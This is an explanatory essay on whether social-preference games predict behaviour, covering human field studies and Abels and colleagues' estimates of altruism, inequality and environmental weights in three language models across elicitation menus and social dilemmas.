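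The Barcelona data that Cera Palatsi and colleagues used as their benchmark fit this pattern. Besides the envious and trustful players, 20 percent were optimists, who cooperated when mutual cooperation paid more than defecting against a cooperator. Another 21 percent were pessimists, who cooperated when cooperating had the better worst-case payoff. Only 12 percent followed no consistent rule across the games. The original experimenters derived these rules from the same choices they describe, so the data are evidence that most players chose consistently, but not yet evidence that the rules predict other choices.

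Behaviour outside the laboratory is much harder to predict. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had 363 people come to a London laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving money to charity. On the second, they played seven games, with real money paid for one of them. On the third, they did an unrelated task and left with £30 in notes and coins. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them to carry some boxes, lend a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

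The games predicted one another fairly well. Sixteen of the 24 pairs of game decisions were statistically significantly correlated. (The paper gives 32 out of 48, which appears to count each pair twice.) But only one of the 48 correlations between a game decision and behaviour outside the games was significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce two or three. Three of the eight game decisions correlated significantly with participants' reports of their past behaviour, and none of these correlations was above 0.2.

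Only 44 to 73 participants had usable data for each field situation, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.23 to 0.30 to be significant, even for decisions that everyone made. The version published in 2019, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. The average correlation between games and behaviour in the field was 0.14, and 39.7 percent of the correlations were significant. A correlation of 0.14 would usually not have been significant in the London experiment, so its results don't contradict the meta-analysis. A correlation of that size means the games explain only about 2 percent of the variation in field behaviour.

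Part of the weakness could come from noise, since anyone might hurry past a charity collector on a given afternoon. The standard correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the act)

If the game had a reliability of 0.6 and a single act in another setting had a reliability of 0.3, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.33 to an observed correlation of 0.14. Noise is a less plausible explanation for a low correlation in a language model, because researchers can repeat both tasks thousands of times and in many wordings.

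### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Abels and colleagues tested whether elicitation tasks predict what language models do in strategic games. They estimate a model's preferences and its mistakes at the same time, using what they call the Preference-Behavior Model. Its utility function is

U = {m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − g·|X − Y| + e·E} / 10

Here X is the chooser's total payoff, Y is the partner's, and E is an environmental score that doesn't add to anyone's earnings. The weight on money is m, and a (altruism) is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's payoff. At a = 0 only the chooser's payoff counts, at a = 0.5 both payoffs count equally, and at a = 1 only the partner's counts. The weight on the gap between the payoffs is g, which is positive if the chooser dislikes a gap and negative if the chooser likes one. The weight on the environment is e, and m, |g| and e add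 to one.

This function penalises a gap equally whichever player is ahead, and the parameter a can't be negative, so it can't represent anyone who is more averse to being behind than to being ahead. Fitting it to the average person in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, who puts a weight of −0.53 on the other player's payoff when behind and 0.33 when ahead, would require an a of −0.1.

The choice rule starts with the value Q of each action, which is the change in utility it should bring. Abels and colleagues calculate Q in two ways. One looks ahead to the end of the game, with a discount factor δ (delta) that shrinks the value of later rounds, and the other considers only the current round. For each version, the probability of an action is

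p(action) = exp(γQ + bR) / sum of exp(γQ + bR) over all actions

As in Charness and Rabin's formula, γ measures precision. R is 1 if the action repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise, so b captures a tendency to repeat or switch. The final probability combines both versions with random errors:

P(action) = (1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·p(looking ahead) + ω·p(current round only)] + ε/11

The parameter ω is the probability of considering only the current round, and ε is the probability of choosing at random among the 11 possible actions. A model might contribute little because it puts no weight on its partner's payoff or because it fails to look ahead. Estimating all the parameters together allows for either explanation, but the data aren't always enough to tell them apart.

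### Fifteen instruments and three dilemmas

The elicitation battery has 15 instruments with 220 menus in total. In six instruments, with 165 of the menus, the model divides money between itself and a passive recipient. These six include token budgets, the SVO slider and the Equality Equivalence Test. The other nine measure how much a model would give up for an environmental cause, for example by donating tokens to a non-profit or paying to retire European emission permits. These are one-shot choices, so the choice rule needs only γ and ε.

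The strategic games are three social dilemmas:

- In the public goods game, each contributed token returns part of a token to the contributor and part to the partner, and the two parts add up to more than one.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock. Each player's effort reduces the other's returns, and the stock collapses if they take too much.

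A selfish player sometimes helps the partner in the last two games. Suppose the threshold in the collective-risk dilemma is 10 tokens, the partner contributes 5, and missing the threshold destroys all remaining tokens with 90 percent probability. Contributing 5 leaves the player with 5 tokens for certain, while contributing nothing leaves 1 on average. A selfish player should therefore contribute, which also benefits the partner.

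Abels and colleagues tested three recent open-weight models of moderate size: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B.

### Generous on menus, selfish in play

Without a persona, all three models had an a of about 0.5 in the elicitation tasks and close to zero in every game. The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings. By these estimates, the models' choices in the elicitation tasks favoured the largest total payoff, however it was divided, while their choices in the games favoured almost only their own payoff.

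In the public goods game, these estimates imply opposite choices. Suppose a contributed token returns i to the contributor and t to the partner. If the two players' returns are on the same scale and the environment plays no role, a player with no concern for inequality should contribute everything in the final round when

a > (1 − i) / (1 − i + t)

and nothing when a is lower. Across the scenarios, i and t range from 0.525 to 0.975, so the threshold lies between 0.025 and 0.475. A player with an a of 0.5 should always contribute everything, and one with an a of zero never should.

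The weight on the environment was also high in the elicitation tasks but much lower in the games. It was close to zero for all three models in the common-pool resource dilemma, and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

Different estimates don't always imply different behaviour, so Abels and colleagues used the elicitation estimates to predict choices in the final round of each game. The models had no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning couldn't explain a wrong prediction. All three models earned more for themselves in all three games than the elicitation estimates predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned a lot and left their partners with little. Saponara and colleagues also found no clear relationship between SVO scores and centipede play, though they tested only eight models.

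It is less clear whether choices in one elicitation task predict choices in another. Abels and colleagues describe a test in which they leave out each instrument in turn and predict its choices from the others, but they don't report how accurate those predictions were.

### Assigned personas and predictions between games

The researchers then gave each model 24 personas. One persona's only priority is "choosing the option that leaves you materially best off", while others put weight on the partner, equality, the environment or some combination. For the 23 personas with a defined target, the researchers compared the intended weights with those they estimated from the models' choices. The correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool resource dilemma and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks.

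These correlations are high partly because many of the personas are extreme. The average estimates show less precision in between:

| Intended weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment 1 | 0.42 to 0.99, depending on the game | 0.95 |

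In the games, a persona with a weight of one third on money behaved almost the same on average as one with a weight of one half. The purely environmental persona behaved very differently across games, with an estimated weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool resource dilemma.

The persona results show that the games and the statistical method can detect altruism, so a failure to detect it doesn't explain the gap between menus and games. The altruism estimate from the games was near zero without a persona, but close to 1 when the prompt told a model to care only about other people's payoffs.

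Abels and colleagues next tested predictions within each game by fitting their statistical model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicting choices in the rest. The full model predicted better than a version that kept the personas' intended weights and re-estimated only the mistakes, so the language models departed from their personas systematically. It also predicted better than a version that estimated the preferences but assumed nearly perfect play.

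To predict choices across games, they took all the parameters from one game and recalculated the value of each action under another game's rules, without further adjustments. They compared the results with an idealised player who had the persona's intended weights and almost always chose the best action. The transferred parameters usually predicted the model's choices as accurately as the idealised player did, or more accurately. They did modestly worse for Qwen's choices in the common-pool resource dilemma, and for Muse's public goods choices when the parameters came from the common-pool dilemma. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma were the most informative, possibly because it shares features with both of the other games.

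The transferred parameters also assigned higher probabilities than the idealised player to the choices the models actually made, but this is an easier test. The idealised player assigns a probability near zero to almost every action other than its preferred one, so any method that allows for ordinary variation will score better.

A more serious limitation is that the predictions from one game to another used only the conditions with personas. Telling a model to protect the environment in both games can make its behaviour consistent even if it has no stable tendencies of its own. The transfer results mainly show that each model interprets an instruction similarly across games, which is useful for directing an agent but doesn't establish that the model has preferences of its own.

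Abels and colleagues also didn't test elicitation and games as predictors under the same conditions. They tested elicitation-based predictions of game choices without personas and game-based predictions with personas, and they don't report the accuracy of both methods on the same choices. They do compare the estimates themselves. With personas, estimates of the weights on money and the environment agreed better between games than between elicitation and games. For altruism in Gemma and Qwen, elicitation estimates agreed with a game's estimates about as well as another game's did.

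Without personas, all three models showed near-zero altruism in all three games. This is encouraging evidence of stability across games, but results from three similar models can't show whether a model that is more altruistic than the others in one game would also be more altruistic in another, which is what the human correlations measure.

### What could explain the gap

The same models chose from menus and played the games, so their size and openness can't explain why they chose differently in the two settings. The result might not hold for larger models, though, and Li and Shirado's results show that even leading models can differ greatly in how much they cooperate.

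Wrong beliefs about the partner are also an unlikely explanation, because the prompt disclosed the partner's rule. But scripting the partner may have created a difference of its own. A model may give less weight to a partner that follows a fixed rule than to the passive recipient of a gift. It may also reciprocate, giving less to the partners that never contributed. Because the utility function has no term for reciprocity, the estimate of altruism could reflect this response. Comparing the estimates for partners that always contribute with those for partners that never do would show how much reciprocity matters.

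The rest of the utility function could explain some of the gap, especially for the environment. In the elicitation tasks, environmental benefits are tokens for a non-profit or for retiring permits. In the games, they are abstract units on a scale that the researchers chose. A model could consistently value a donation to a real cause more than points on an environmental score. This explanation is weaker for altruism, because both settings describe the two players' payoffs in tokens. A more flexible function might change the estimates, but a model that gave its partner's payoff roughly equal weight would still contribute generously in many of the public goods scenarios.

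Longer reasoning in the games than in the elicitation tasks could produce a gap in the observed direction, since extended reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in some of the models that Li and Shirado tested. Abels and colleagues specify low reasoning effort for the elicitation tasks but give no setting for the games. Even with the same setting, a model might reason for longer about a game with more rules.

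Wording is another possible explanation. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona. The model also has to weigh money, inequality and the environment together in the games, while most menus involve only one or two of these.

In the final round, the difference between elicitation and strategy almost disappears, because the model can work out what the partner will do. In a public goods game where i and t are both 0.75 and the partner contributes 5 tokens, the choice is equivalent to this menu:

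| Contribution | Model's earnings in the round | Partner's earnings in the round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.75 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| 10 | 11.25 | 16.25 |

Researchers could present these payoffs as a plain list of allocations, with all 11 options, no story and the same reasoning setting. If the model gave generously from the list but contributed nothing in the game, the difference would be due to the presentation. If it kept the money in both, the elicitation instruments would probably differ from the game in some other way, such as the payoffs on offer. This would test the explanation better than adding more games, because it changes one thing at a time.

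People's measured preferences also shift between dictator experiments and strategic games. In the meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, the weight people put on the other player's payoff when they are behind is 0.46 lower in strategic games. For the three language models, the drop is about 0.5. The human figures come from different experiments with different participants, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, a large drop is not by itself evidence that models lack preferences, because a group of people can become less generous in strategic games and keep roughly the same order from most to least generous.

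### From games to practical tasks

Predictions of how a model will behave in practice matter most to people deploying it, but have the least evidence to support them. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that scored language models on social preference games and then compared those scores with how the same models negotiated, allocated real resources or worked as agents. Abels and colleagues cite work by Yamin and colleagues as evidence that what models state or reveal in elicitation doesn't always predict what they do later, but that work concerns models' beliefs rather than their social preferences.

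*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior* (2025) tests models on a practical task, negotiating as a buyer or seller, but compares the results with general ability tests instead of social preference games. Models that scored higher on tests of knowledge, coding, mathematics and science generally won more negotiations and got better prices. Gemini 1.5 Flash did poorly on both the tests and the negotiations. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which did well, changed their negotiating behaviour less than other models when the prompt gave them a different persona. All of these models are now old.

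The link with ability makes it hard to validate a social preference score through negotiation. A model that sells at a high price may put little weight on the buyer's payoff, or it may be good at bargaining. If more capable models also tended to be less generous in games, generosity would appear to predict low prices even if it had no effect on the negotiation. A better task would depend less on bargaining skill by letting the model help the other party at a known cost, for example by mentioning a discount that the buyer has overlooked.

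Offers fell when Cook and colleagues disguised their dictator game as a currency trade. This is the closest evidence from social preference games, and it is a reason for caution about using dictator gifts to predict how a model will trade. However, the trade was still a fictional one described in a prompt.

Comparing models also requires many of them. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and with 30 it has to exceed about 0.36. Both thresholds are well above 0.14, the typical correlation between people's behaviour in games and in the field. Models from the same family aren't independent, so the effective number is smaller. Researchers could instead study one model across many practical situations and test whether its game-based weights predict when it will help. This would also be more useful to a company, which usually deploys one model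 and has to anticipate its decisions case by case.
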